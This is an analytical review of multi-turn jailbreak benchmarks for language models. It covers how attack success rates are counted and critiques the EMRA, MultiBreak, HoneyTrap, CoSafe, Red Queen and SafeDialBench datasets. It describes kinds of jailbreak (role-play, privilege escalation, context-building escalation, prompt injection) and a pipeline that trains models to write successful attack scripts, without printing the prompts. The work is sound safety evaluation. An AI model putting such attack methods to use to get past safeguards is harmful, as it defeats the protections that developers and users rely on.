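# Benchmarks of evolving multi-turn attacks on language models: how they are built and whether they reflect real attackers

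## What a multi-turn attack benchmark is and what its scores mean

A multi-turn attack benchmark is a standard test of whether a language model keeps to its safety rules when someone spends a whole conversation trying to get round them. Developers train chatbots to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or malware. An input that gets the model to help anyway is called a jailbreak. The benchmark supplies many attempted jailbreaks, and a researcher runs them against one or more models and measures how often they work. Researchers use these success rates to compare models and to argue that a new defence has made a model safer.

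### The parts of a test

Each test starts from a base request, the plain harmful request that the attack tries to get answered. An attacker turns it into the messages that the target model (the model under attack) receives. The attacker can be a person, another language model or a file of prepared messages. A judge then reads the reply and decides whether it counts as harmful help. The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of tries that the judge counts as successes.

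*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) defines the single-message version as a search for a prompt *P* that makes JUDGE(LLM(*P*), *G*) true, where LLM is the target model and *G* is a harmful goal. An attack therefore succeeds whenever the judge says it does, and some judges are more reliable than others. Across the six judges tested in the paper, agreement with human experts ranged from 56% to 90.7% of examples.

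Several multi-turn tests borrow their base requests from three older collections. The first was AdvBench, introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). It has 500 harmful instructions and 500 harmful strings for a model to reproduce. An instruction counts as a success if the model makes a reasonable attempt to carry it out. In *HarmBench* (2024), Mazeika, Phan and colleagues collected 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text only and 110 with an image. They wanted a common standard because they had found at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier papers, and the permitted length of the reply could change the ASR by up to 30%.

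JailbreakBench is smaller, with 100 misuse requests. Chao and colleagues took 18% of them from AdvBench and 27% from HarmBench and a related competition, and wrote the rest themselves. They also added 100 harmless requests on the same topics to show when a model refuses everything near a sensitive subject. Borrowing requests from existing collections lets researchers compare attacks on the same goals, but it can also carry old faults into new tests. Chao and colleagues complain that many earlier datasets contain duplicates and requests that no model could fulfil.

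### From single prompts to conversations

Tests built on these collections used one message and one reply, which is not how most people use a chatbot. The difference probably matters because, according to *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), many safety mechanisms work best when the harmful intent is obvious in a single message and less well when a request takes shape over a long exchange.

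In *SAGE* (2025), a framework for safety evaluation, the failure measure, called the defect rate, roughly doubled when the test moved from one turn to several. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models with single prompts and in conversation for Cisco, a company that sells security products for AI. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had an ASR of 2.74% on single prompts and 24.68% in conversation. The three Amazon Nova models had lower ASRs in conversation than on single prompts, one of them by almost 35 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest ASR on single prompts, while Nova 2 Lite had the lowest in conversation.

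The change in the models' ranking is more useful here than the gap between their single-turn and multi-turn rates. The rates are harder to compare because the single-turn rate counts prompts, while the multi-turn rate counts attacks, and a conversation held about 4.8 attacks on average. GPT-5.4's 24.68% is therefore the share of attacks that succeeded, not the share of conversations in which one did. The change in ranking still suggests that a single-prompt score is a poor guide to how a model will do in conversation, which is enough to justify testing conversations separately.

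### Two kinds of multi-turn attack

A turn is one message from the attacker and the model's reply, and an episode is the whole series of turns spent on one harmful goal. The term "multi-turn" covers two kinds of attack, which Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish clearly in *Stateful Cooperative Agents Safeguarding LLMs Against Evolving Multi-Turn Attacks*.

In a context-building attack, the harmful intent is spread over turns that each look innocent. The attacker might begin with background questions, get the model to accept a framing, and only then make the request more specific. The other kind is a series of independent attempts, in which the attacker asks outright for something harmful, is refused, and asks again in different words or under a different pretext. Each turn is a complete jailbreak attempt, and a reader could recognise most of them without seeing the rest of the conversation.

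This affects both defence and scoring. A filter that looks at one message at a time has a fair chance of catching repeated open requests, but a much smaller chance of catching a goal that no single message contains. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a context-building attacker may not want anything harmful from the early turns, so counting those turns as failed attacks would be odd. With independent attempts, each refusal is a failed attack, so a researcher can sensibly count every turn.

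The distinction is not always clear, because the target model normally sees the whole conversation. A fourth attempt meant to be independent still follows three refusals, which may make the model more likely to refuse again or give the attacker something to argue with. For this reason, a survey with the same first author, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, lets one method carry several labels. The survey covers 45 attack methods and excludes single prompts that contain a made-up dialogue, since the target model never replies to the earlier turns in those.

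### Scripts and attackers that respond

Attacks also differ in when the messages are written. In a scripted attack, all the messages are written before the conversation starts, and the target model receives them in order, whatever it replies. A responsive attacker writes each message after reading the model's last reply. Zhang and colleagues call the first approach offline prompt generation and the second online prompt generation.

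A scripted attack can escalate by increasing the pressure each turn, but it cannot adapt, because its next message does not depend on the target model's reply. For example, a script might have five messages, each more insistent or better disguised than the last. If the model refuses at turn two but offers help with a related harmless task, a responsive attacker could accept the offer and work from there. If the model gives away half of what the attacker wanted, a person would ask for the other half. The script sends message three in both cases. An easy way to check whether an attack adapts is to replace the model's replies with very different ones and see whether the attacker's next message changes.

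This makes a scripted version of the independent-attempts attack slightly odd, because its author wrote the "revision after a refusal" before the target model had refused anything. If the model complies at turn one, the next turn is still a rewording of a request that has already succeeded.

Scripts still have advantages. Every model gets the same messages, other laboratories can repeat the test, and there is no attacking model to pay for. Li and colleagues write in their survey that fixed strategies are simple and reproducible but have limited ability to recover once the target model resists. One of their two examples of such strategies is EMRA, the scripted dataset that Li, Liu and colleagues built to test their defence.

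In practice, many attacks fall in between. Zhang and colleagues compare five attacks, three of which use messages planned before the conversation. All five can revise a message or change course in response to the target model's behaviour, so the three planned attacks are not strictly scripts.

*CompanionSafe* (2026), a benchmark for AI companions, uses a fully responsive set-up. One language model plays a user, with instructions to press on a particular weak point. The model under test plays the companion and does not know which kind of harm the test is about. The researchers generated a new set of 1,300 dialogues at each of four lengths (one, three, five and seven turns), so the seven-turn dialogues are not extensions of the five-turn ones. The drawback of a responsive attacker is that two models tested this way never face quite the same conversation.

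### What an attack success rate counts

An ASR is a fraction whose denominator varies between papers. The rate per attempt is the share of attempts that succeed, where an attempt may be one turn or one prompt. The rate per episode is the share of whole conversations that succeed. The rate per base request is the share of harmful goals that the attacker achieved in at least one conversation.

Take an invented test with five base requests, A to E. The attacker holds two conversations about each, so there are ten conversations, and every one runs for four turns. The judge reads all forty replies and marks the harmful ones:

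| Base request | First conversation | Second conversation |
|---|---|---|
| A | harmful at turns 3 and 4 | none |
| B | harmful at turn 2 | none |
| C | harmful at turn 4 | none |
| D | none | harmful at turn 3 |
| E | none | none |

Five of the forty replies are harmful, so the ASR is 12.5% per attempt. Four of the ten conversations contain a harmful reply, so the ASR is 40% per episode. The attacker succeeded on four of the five requests, so the ASR is 80% per base request. All three figures are correct, but someone promoting a defence would quote the lowest and someone promoting an attack would quote the highest.

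Smaller choices also change the scores. If the judge reads only the final reply of each conversation, only two conversations count as successes, and the rate per episode drops from 40% to 20%. If the attacker stops as soon as it succeeds, the rate per attempt is 11%, or four successes in 36 attempts.

Published work uses most of these rules. *SafeDialBench* (2025) counts a conversation as insecure if any round in it is insecure. *SEMA-Auto* (2026), a paper on an automated attack, judges only the last reply in its standard ASR. Its separate measure, ASR≤*T*@*N*, counts success at any of up to *T* turns in any of *N* conversations. This is the 80% in the example, with *T* = 4 and *N* = 2. Zhang and colleagues report scores as a share of harmful behaviours, and Li, Liu and colleagues report them as a share of dialogues.

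In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that the name "attack success rate" is misleading because it suggests the share of attacks that succeed, whereas jailbreak studies report the share of goals achieved. They add that a study can raise that share just by making success easier to achieve. Resampling, for example, means sending the same request repeatedly and counting any success. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, at least one of *K* tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, so a request that works one time in a hundred will work at least once in 392 tries with probability 0.98. Turns within one conversation are not independent, so the formula does not carry over exactly, but more turns still give the attacker more chances. Interpreting a score therefore requires knowing the budget, which is the number of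 turns, retries and restarts that an attacker may use.

Attack success rates can differ greatly depending on whether they count attempts or scenarios. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a test of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads while it works. Successes are counted the same way as in tests of chat jailbreaks. An automated attacker made 200 attempts on each of 40 coding scenarios. Without an extra layer of detection, 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 31 scenarios (78%). For Claude Opus 5 with extended reasoning on, the figures were 2.68% and 27 scenarios. Fable 5.1's success rate per attempt was therefore more than three times that of Opus 5, although the two models had similar scenario counts.

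The right unit depends on the threat model, meaning who attacks, for what goals, and with what access and resources. The rate per attempt is relevant for an attacker who gets one try before the provider closes the account, and the rate per base request is relevant for one with unlimited patience and fresh accounts. Anthropic calls its own test deliberately permissive, since real attackers rarely get so many tries unnoticed. Discussing measurement validity, the extent to which a score measures what its authors say it measures, requires a stated threat model.

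*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, lists what a multi-turn protocol should report: the maximum number of turns, whether the attacker sees hidden signals from the safety system, whether the conversation restarts between trials, and whether success requires one harmful reply or a completed harmful task. The survey does not compare published attack success rates directly, because the studies differ in requests, turn limits, model versions, judges and stopping rules. That seems the right default for success rates from any two papers.

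### Four views of what a good benchmark needs

Researchers agree more about these parts than about what sort of attacker to include. One view is that scripted escalation is enough, and Li and colleagues built EMRA this way, with fixed sequences that grow more evasive from turn to turn. *MultiBreak* (2026) argues for scale and variety. It holds that existing multi-turn sets are too small or rely too heavily on templates, so a model should generate the attacks in large numbers, and its own set has 10,389 attacks for 2,665 harmful intents. Others hold that people must write the attacks. In practice these people are red teamers, whom a developer or researcher pays or invites to test a system by attacking it. A fourth view is that the attacker must respond to the defence, whether a person or a model writes the attacks. Anthropic takes this view in the same system card, where it warns that fixed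 collections of known attacks can give "a false sense of security", since a model may resist all of them and still fall to a new one.

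## The case for scripted escalation: the EMRA dataset

Li and colleagues point out that most jailbreak datasets treat each prompt as an isolated case, while an attacker who is refused can try again in different words. A defence that judges each message separately gains nothing from having just blocked a similar one. They argue that a flat refusal can even help the attacker, because it shows which wording failed. They therefore want a test of "robustness under escalation", meaning whether a defence that stops the first attempt also stops later, better disguised ones.

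A fixed script can do much of that job. It supplies a conversation for defences that keep a record of earlier messages, and it sends every defence the same messages. EMRA also labels each message by attack type, so a researcher can see which types get through. The attacker doesn't need to adapt for any of this, but the messages do need to get harder to resist as the episode goes on, and the score needs to reflect the whole episode, and EMRA is weak on both.

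### What EMRA contains

EMRA starts from the 100 misuse requests in JailbreakBench. For each one, it includes the base request, one rephrasing by GPT-4, and 50 versions that wrap the request in a jailbreak template, a ready-made text that can be used with any request. That makes 52 messages per base request and 5,200 in total. EMRA also includes, for each base request, an example of the answer a model gives when it fails to refuse, which isn't counted as a message.

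The paper describes its 5,200 items inconsistently. The dataset section calls them queries "organized into multi-turn episodes", while the conclusion calls them "5,200 escalating attack sequences". Only the first description fits the arithmetic. A reader who relied on the conclusion would think EMRA was about half the size of MultiBreak, but MultiBreak covers almost 27 times as many base requests.

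The templates come from the public code repository of an older defence called GoalPriority. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization*, had gathered them from four papers of the same year. They sorted them into eight types, which EMRA keeps under partly different names, and measured how often each type worked on the undefended models of the time:

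| Type | Templates | What the message does | ASR on ChatGPT, 2023 | ASR on GPT-4, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single role-play | 8 | asks the model to play one character | 93.8% | 70.6% |
| Multiple role-play | 7 | asks for several characters, usually a good one and a bad one | 87.1% | 20.0% |
| Privilege escalation | 6 | pretends to switch on an unrestricted mode | 75.0% | 75.8% |
| Attention shifting | 8 | restricts the form of the reply or hides the request in a harmless task | 56.9% | 36.9% |
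| Automatic generation | 10 | uses machine-made variants of human templates | 79.0% | 62.5% |
| Gradient | 4 | adds text that an optimisation program found | 41.2% | 42.5% |
| Perturbation | 4 | changes the spelling or encoding of the request | 21.2% | 21.2% |
| Combination | 3 | joins a template to a perturbation | 5.0% | 26.7% |

The ASR per attempt over all 50 templates was 66.4% on ChatGPT and 48.3% on GPT-4. These figures are somewhat inflated because Zhang, Yang and colleagues used the 20 harmful questions that had worked best in earlier research, but the templates clearly worked in 2023. They were more than two years old when EMRA first appeared in April 2026, and anyone training a model could have downloaded them by then. Templated messages succeeded only 1% to 3% of the time on GPT-5 with four of the five older defences in the comparison.

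The success rates cast doubt on the idea that the EMRA script escalates. Li and colleagues describe attackers moving from the plain question to rephrasings and finally to templates, which they regard as the most sophisticated stage. They give no order for the 50 templates themselves. Their main results cover six defences on three models, and in 12 of these 18 combinations the GPT-4 rephrasings succeeded more often than the templates. With the defence PAT on GPT-5, for example, rephrasings succeeded 18.7% of the time and templates 2.7%. An attacker who follows the script will often improve on the plain question by rephrasing it, then send 50 template messages that are less likely to work.

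The most likely explanation is that current models recognise famous templates but not fresh rewordings. If so, replacing the templates with recent ones would fix the problem only until those became familiar too, so a scripted benchmark of this kind probably needs new templates regularly.

### The defence behind EMRA

The defence that Li and colleagues wanted to test consists of four language-model agents with different instructions. The Deferring Agent estimates how suspicious the conversation has become and can stall with vague replies. Its score at turn *t* is

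*S*(*t*) = σ( Σ λ^(*t*−*k*) · *f*(*x*_*k*) ), summed over turns *k* = 1 to *t*,

where *f*(*x*_*k*) is the suspicion attached to message *k*, λ makes older messages count for less, and σ squeezes the total into a fixed range. If λ were 0.5, a message from two turns ago would count a quarter as much as the current one. The Tempting Agent drafts a decoy, which is an answer that looks helpful and leads nowhere, and keeps it consistent with earlier decoys. The Forensic Agent writes a running report on the attack. The System Agent then reads all of this and picks one of five actions: monitor, delay, misdirect, refuse or escalate.

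EMRA's order of messages suits this design rather well because each episode opens with the harmful request in plain words. The suspicion score should already be high when the disguised versions arrive. A real attacker could skip the plain request, or start a new conversation after each refusal so that it contains no record of the earlier attempts.

The central claim is that keeping such a record helps. Li and colleagues ran the system with no agents, with the Tempting Agent alone, with that agent plus one other, and with all four. Results improved as they added agents, and they credit the shared record of the attack for most of the benefit. But these set-ups all differ in the number of agents. Li and colleagues do not report the more direct test of keeping all four agents and erasing the record between turns. Shuffling the messages would also have been informative and, with a script, very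 easy.

### The 69% fall in attack success

In the headline result, the new defence lowers ASR by 69% on average "relative to evaluated state-of-the-art baselines". The baselines are five existing defences that all work on the prompt. PAT and RPO add optimised text to it, Self-Reminder adds an instruction to behave responsibly, GoalPriority tells the model to put safety before helpfulness, and SecurityLingua compresses the prompt to expose risky intentions.

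The table below uses the paper's multi-turn ASR. The means and the falls are recalculated from its results.

| Target model | Mean of five baselines | Best baseline | New defence | Fall from the mean | Fall from the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.6% | 3.0% (GoalPriority) | 1.1% | 85% | 63% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 10.8% | 2.8% (GoalPriority) | 2.6% | 76% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.6% | 6.8% (Self-Reminder) | 6.0% | 52% | 12% |
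| All three | 10.3% | 4.2% | 3.2% | 69% | 23% |

The 69% therefore matches a comparison with the average of all five baselines on all three models. For anyone choosing a defence, it is more useful to compare the new one with the best alternative, since adding a useless sixth baseline to the average would have increased the reported improvement. Against the best alternative on each model, the improvement is large on GPT-5 and small on the other two. On Gemini-2.5-Pro the gap is 0.2 percentage points, well inside the margins printed beside the figures.

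GoalPriority may have had a slight advantage here, because its developers tested it on this same collection of templates. It also adds much less overhead. It only adds a block of instructions and two worked examples to the prompt, whereas the four agents need several extra model calls per turn and reduce the number of requests the system can handle by about 20%. The agents also slightly lower the quality of ordinary answers, from 8.43 to 7.82 out of 10 on GPT-5, and wrongly flag some harmless messages. The extra protection might justify these drawbacks for GPT-5, but there seems to be little reason to use the agents with Gemini-2.5-Pro.

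An earlier version of the paper, *CoopGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), appeared in April with the same ASR and deception results but a headline fall of 78.9%. The newer figure is better supported because it follows from the published numbers. The agents ran on GPT-4 according to the April version and on GPT-5 according to the August one. Two different models are very unlikely to produce results identical to three decimal places, so one of the descriptions is probably wrong.

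### What the multi-turn rate counts

Li and colleagues' published ASR figures don't fit a per-episode rate, even though they describe ASR as a share of dialogues.

Every episode is supposed to include the rephrased question. If any harmful reply made an episode count as a success, the multi-turn ASR could not be lower than the ASR for rephrased questions alone. But it is lower in 16 of the 18 combinations. With PAT on GPT-5, for example, 18.7% of rephrased questions succeeded, while the multi-turn ASR is 7.0%.

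A plain average of three other rates in the same row fits the multi-turn ASR much better. In 16 of the 18 combinations, the multi-turn ASR is within 0.1 percentage points of the mean of the rates for direct, rephrased and templated questions. For the new defence on GPT-5, those rates are 0%, 2.3% and 1.0%, and their mean is the reported 1.1%. The deceptive rates for the new defence follow the same pattern. So the "multi-turn" score looks like an average over three kinds of message, and running each message in a separate conversation could have given much the same number.

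One of the two exceptions is the new defence on Gemini-2.5-Pro, where the reported figure is 2.6% but the plain mean is 2.87%. GoalPriority's plain mean on that model is 2.83%, so the new defence's narrow lead disappears if we use the plain mean, which matches the reported figures nearly everywhere else.

The averaging also gives one rephrased question the same weight as 50 templated ones. If every message counted equally, GoalPriority and the new defence would be almost level on GPT-5, at about 1.1% and 1.0%. On Gemini-2.5-Pro the new defence would let through roughly twice as much, 2.3% against 1.1%. (These are approximations, because the paper averages templated questions over the eight types and the types differ in size.)

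None of these averages describes an attacker who can keep trying, which was the reason for building EMRA. Suppose an attacker may send all 52 messages for a base request and needs one to work. Using the new defence's rates on GPT-5, and assuming that the tries succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0) × (1 − 0.023) × (1 − 0.01)^50 ≈ 0.41.

The defence with an ASR of 1.1% in the paper would then fail on about 41% of base requests. The calculation gives 44% for GoalPriority, so most of the 63% improvement disappears too. This is because both defences have the same 1% rate on templates, and with 50 templates that rate determines nearly all of the result.

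The assumption of independence is probably false. Some requests are easier to get answered than others, so successes tend to cluster, which lowers the share of requests that ever succeed. A 1% rate over 5,000 templated messages means about 50 harmful replies. The attacker would succeed on only 2% or 3% of requests if all 50 replies concerned a single request, but on as many as 52% if each concerned a different one. The average rate is the same in both cases, but the researchers could easily tell them apart by counting the requests with at least one harmful reply.

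A separate experiment by Li and colleagues gives some evidence for the lower end. It followed conversations with GPT-5 and a newer DeepSeek model for up to 20 turns. PAT and RPO let more attacks through as the conversations went on, while the attack success rate against the new defence stayed below 2%. If each turn were an independent try at the GPT-5 rates above, about 18% of 20-turn episodes should contain a success. Either the successes cluster heavily in a few episodes, or this experiment does not count an episode as a success after one harmful reply. Clustering would be good news for the defence, but the odd behaviour of the main ASR makes the second explanation hard to rule out.

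### Deception and attacker cost

Two further measures concern the defence's effect on the attacker. The deceptive rate is the share of dialogues in which the judge finds that the model misled the attacker without giving harmful help. The new defence averages 34.1%, more than six times the rate of the strongest baselines, but the baselines are not designed to deceive. A defence that refused every harmful request would have a perfect ASR of zero and also a deceptive rate of zero. The measure confirms that the decoys appear, but it provides little evidence about whether they make a model safer than refusals would.

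Li and colleagues argue that an attacker who receives a refusal knows to try something else, while one who receives a decoy, a plausible dead end, may waste time on it or stop, believing the attack has worked. This could well be true of people, and perhaps of attacking models. But EMRA's attacks follow a script, which a decoy cannot fool, so the dataset cannot test the main advantage claimed for deception. Testing it would require an attacker that reads the replies and can be fooled by them.

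The measure of attacker effort has a similar problem. Li and colleagues count the average number of attacker tokens (the word fragments that models process) per dialogue, and report that their defence raises it by 198.83% compared with the baselines. If the messages were fixed in advance and every defence received all of them, the count would be the same each time, so something else must have varied. Perhaps the conversations ended early under some defences, since the paper describes PAT and SecurityLingua as terminating interactions. The paper also says that Li and colleagues' defence forces "substantially longer adversarial inputs", which sounds more like an attacker that writes new messages in response.

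The choice of templates would also matter. EMRA's automatically generated prompts are 864 to 1,964 tokens long, while those of its shortest type are 19 to 38. A conversation that reached one long template would therefore appear to take more effort from the attacker than one with ten short ones. Without knowing which messages each conversation included, it is hard to treat the increase as extra effort imposed by the defence. Copying an old template also takes an attacker almost no effort, however long it is.

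The choice of agents also complicates the comparison between models. According to the August paper, GPT-5 agents defend all three target models. When the target is DeepSeek-V3, the baselines only modify its prompt, while the new defence adds several calls to another developer's model. Part of any improvement may therefore come from the extra model rather than from cooperation or memory. A fairer comparison would have placed a single GPT-5 filter in front of DeepSeek-V3 or run the four agents on DeepSeek-V3 itself.

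The target model still matters, even though the new defence uses GPT-5 agents. The defence's ASR is more than five times as high on DeepSeek-V3 as on GPT-5. It let through 13.8% of rephrased questions to DeepSeek-V3, while Self-Reminder, which only adds reminders, let through 7.9%.

### Checks on the judge

The scoring of individual replies is one of the more careful parts of the work. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 rate replies from 1 to 5, with 1 for a refusal, 2 for successful misdirection, and 4 or 5 for harmful help. Many older studies looked for refusal phrases such as "Sorry" and counted a reply without one as a success for the attacker, a method that would have treated every decoy as a jailbreak.

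They then checked whether the results depended on using GPT-4 as the judge. Agreement rates across three underlying models ranged from 92% to 96%. A DeepSeek model and human raters, who did not know which defence had produced each reply, also rescored the defences. They report that the new defence had the lowest ASR and the highest deceptive rate under all three kinds of judge. This is decent evidence that the ranking is not specific to GPT-4.

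Two doubts remain about the scores. First, a convincing decoy is designed to look like real help, so a rater without expertise in chemistry or computer security might mistake a harmful answer in those fields for a decoy, or the reverse. Second, replies that score 3 count towards neither rate, and it would be useful to know whether they contained partial help. The adversarial dialogues in the consistency check averaged between 2.04 and 2.11. If their scores were spread like those in the main test, where about a third scored 2 and very few scored 4 or 5, there must have been roughly as many 3s as outright refusals.

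### The group's other dataset

Much the same group had already published a similar defence, *HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026), in January 2026. It also has four agents, which delay, mislead, record and coordinate, but its dataset, MTJ-Pro, is quite different from EMRA. MTJ-Pro contains 100 attacks that build up context over three to ten turns, and 100 harmless conversations of the same lengths to check that the defence does not spoil normal use. The two datasets could therefore complement each other.

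*HoneyTrap* also gives a formula for its scoring rule, which counts a conversation as a success for the attacker if at least one reply scores 4 or more. EMRA's definition seems to describe the same per-episode rate. With the defence in place, the ASR by this measure was 6.4% on GPT-3.5, 5.7% on GPT-4, 14.0% on Llama 3.1 and 9.4% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. These rates are higher than the EMRA figures, but the models are older, so we can't tell from the gap which kind of attack is stronger.

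The headline figure has the same weakness as the later one. The paper reports an average fall of 68.77% compared with existing defences, but the falls against the best baseline on each model are between 37% and 64%. Those falls are still considerable, and they vary less than the improvements on EMRA. However, the dataset is small, especially once Li, Lin and colleagues divide it into seven strategies. Role-play has only four conversations, so a single harmful reply changes its rate by 25 percentage points.

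The check with other judges is less reassuring here than in the EMRA paper. The results contradict the text's claim that HoneyTrap had the lowest ASR under every judge. On a sample of 100 dialogues, the DeepSeek judge gave it an ASR of 7%, against 2% for Self-Reminder. Human raters gave it 6%, against 5% for Self-Reminder and 6% for GoalPriority. The differences among the human ratings are too small to mean much, but they don't support a lead over the two simplest defences. HoneyTrap did keep its lead in misleading the attacker, with human raters giving it 54% against 23% for the next best defence.

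## The case for generating attacks at scale: MultiBreak and earlier datasets

MTJ-Pro's four role-play conversations are too few to show how well a model resists role-play, and gaps like this are one reason some researchers want machines to write the attacks. *MultiBreak*, released by Jialin Song and colleagues in May 2026, sorts harmful requests into 26 topics. If a dataset of 537 conversations covered those topics evenly, each would have about 21 conversations, and an ASR of 50% on one topic would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. Spread the same way, MultiBreak's 10,389 conversations would give a margin of about 5 points. Conversations about the same base request probably tend to succeed or fail together, which would bring the margin nearer to 10 points, still a large improvement.

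Song and colleagues have two further complaints about older datasets. Small changes in wording can decide whether an attack works, so a dataset with one wording per request may miss a weakness that another wording would expose. Older datasets also contain many requests that mean nearly the same thing. When Song and colleagues removed these, at most 76% of the requests in any older multi-turn dataset remained. They also merged AdvBench with nine other single-prompt collections and removed overlaps, which left only 125 of AdvBench's 520 instructions.

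Machine generation might also solve EMRA's problem of ageing templates. Once models recognise the old attacks, a researcher can run the generator again, which should be much cheaper than asking people to write thousands of new conversations.

### Three earlier datasets

Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) built *CoSafe* from 100 harmful questions in each of the 14 categories of BeaverTails, a large public collection for safety research. GPT-4 expanded each question into a three-turn dialogue. The harmful question comes last and refers to its subject only indirectly, so the model being tested has to work out the meaning from earlier turns. When GPT-4 refused, the researchers stepped in by hand. All 1,400 dialogues cost about $400, or 29 cents each.

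Yu and colleagues checked 50 dialogues and found that in 3 of them, rewriting had changed the meaning of the final question or weakened the question. Two of the five models gave harmful replies less often to the dialogues than to the plain questions, and Llama 3's rate fell from 34.9% to 11%. The paper still gives Llama 3 an ASR of 30.5%, because it defines ASR by the drop from the plain question to the dialogue in the harmlessness scores GPT-4 assigned. That figure is not comparable with any other ASR here.

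*Red Queen* (Jiang, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) also took 1,400 requests from BeaverTails but combined each with 40 templates to make 56,000 conversations. A Llama model wrote the templates, and in all of them the user claims to be protecting people from someone else's plan. The 40 templates appear to be ten storylines, each in four lengths, one of which is a single message. If so, about 14,000 of the 56,000 attacks described as multi-turn have only one turn.

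Jiang and colleagues trained models to respond safely to 11,200 successful attacks from this dataset, 20 for each combination of template and harm category. On attacks left out of the training, the ASR against the largest Llama 3.1 model fell from 50.2% to 0.1%. But those attacks used the same 40 templates, so the model may only have learned to recognise ten storylines. Leaving a few storylines out of the training would have been a better test.

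*SafeDialBench* involved far more human work. Annotators played the user in live chats with GPT-4, Doubao and ChatGLM, and wrote each message after reading the last reply. About 15 annotators a day reviewed one another's dialogues. Experts then sampled 20% to 50% of the day's dialogues and sent the whole day's work back if fewer than 95% of the sample passed. The dataset has 4,053 dialogues of three to ten turns, covering seven attack methods and 22 settings such as healthcare and sport. About half are in English and half in Chinese.

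However, the dialogues are fixed by the time anyone tests a model with them. The new model receives the recorded history as if it had taken part in that conversation. The attacker was responsive while the annotators wrote the dialogue, but cannot adapt to the new model's replies.

Song and colleagues compared MultiBreak with these three datasets and with MHJ, a set of 537 conversations by human red teamers. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduced MHJ. The counts of distinct requests and the diversity scores below come from Song and colleagues.

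| Dataset | Conversations | Turns | Source of the attacker's messages | Distinct base requests | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSafe | 1,400 | 3 | GPT-4 | 961 | 0.843 |
| MHJ | 537 | 2–34 | people | 406 | 0.810 |
| SafeDialBench (English part) | 2,037 | 3–10 | people in live chats | 1,078 | 0.762 |
| Red Queen | 56,000 | 1, 3–5 | 40 machine-written templates | 656 | 0.680 |
| MultiBreak | 10,389 | 2–6 | models trained to attack | 2,665 | 0.942 |

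The number of conversations is a poor measure of a dataset's variety. Red Queen has more than five times as many conversations as MultiBreak but only a quarter as many distinct requests.

### How MultiBreak generates and filters its scripts

Song and colleagues pooled base requests, which they call intents, from the ten single-prompt collections and removed near-duplicates, leaving 3,010 intents. For training examples, they gathered conversations from five older multi-turn datasets, including the four in the table. When two conversations were nearly the same, they kept the one that worked better. They also dropped conversations that rarely succeeded against seven closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which left 2,201.

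They then trained three small open models on these examples to write attacks. Instructions alone work badly because safety-trained models often refuse or write something unrelated. In one comparison, a Mistral model used as an attacker had an attack success rate of 2% with instructions alone and 25% after training.

In each round, the generators write scripts of two to six turns for the base requests in the pool. Several target models answer each script, and judges mark the answers. Three quantities then decide what happens to the script:

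- Success is the share of verdicts, over all pairs of target model and judge, that count the answer as harmful.
- Disagreement is the standard deviation of those verdicts.
- Faithfulness is the similarity in meaning between the script and the base request. A separate model turns both texts into lists of numbers, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists.

The pipeline accepts a script if success is at least 0.75 and faithfulness is at least 0.5. It sends a script for rewriting if faithfulness is high enough but success is too low, provided disagreement is at least 0.2. It discards everything else. A separate rule discards scripts that drew an obvious refusal.

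With four target models and two judges, each script gets eight verdicts. If a share *p* of them are "harmful", their standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is already 0.33 for one harmful verdict in eight. Leaving faithfulness aside, the pipeline therefore accepts a script with six or more harmful verdicts, rewrites one with between one and five, and discards one with none. At this threshold, the disagreement test only requires that a script worked at least once, although Song and colleagues describe disagreement as a way to find the most informative scripts.

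Another model rewrites the script into five to ten new versions, and a version enters the dataset if its success reaches 0.75. The rewriting model isn't given the base request, and the published algorithm doesn't check faithfulness again. This seems risky given the drift that Yu and colleagues found in CoSafe. The model's instructions are to preserve the original topic and task, so the problem may be small, but a second faithfulness check would have been easy to add.

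Song and colleagues add the accepted scripts to the training data, remove the base requests for those scripts from the pool, and retrain the generators for the next round. The generators improve quickly at first and then level off. One exceeded an ASR of 50% against a Qwen model within five rounds.

Of the 3,010 base requests in the pool, 345 ended up with no accepted script, so MultiBreak is probably missing the requests that models resisted best. A model that is unusually good at refusing those requests would not score higher on MultiBreak for it.

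### What the diversity score measures

The diversity score describes how evenly a dataset covers harmful topics. Song and colleagues used GPT-5 to group the topic labels of the public datasets into 26 and then relabelled every dataset. If *p*_*i* is the share of conversations on topic *i*, the score is

*D* = −( Σ *p*_*i* log *p*_*i* ) / log 26, summed over topics *i* = 1 to 26.

*D* is 1 if every topic is equally common and 0 if every conversation is on the same topic. The scores are easier to interpret as 26^*D*, which is the number of equally common topics that would give the same score. MultiBreak's 0.942 is equivalent to about 21 or 22 topics, CoSafe's 0.843 to about 16, and Red Queen's 0.680 to about 9.

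CoSafe and Red Queen both drew 100 items from each of the same 14 BeaverTails categories. Fourteen equally common topics would score 0.81, yet oddly, one dataset scores above that and the other far below it. The difference may come from the particular questions or from how Red Queen shortens them into actions, but it suggests that the score depends a good deal on the relabelling.

A bigger limitation is that the score doesn't measure the form of the attack. A single template applied equally to all 26 topics would score a perfect 1, and CoSafe ranks second even though it uses one technique throughout. This matters because the complaint about Red Queen was that its conversations take the same few forms, which a topic score cannot reveal.

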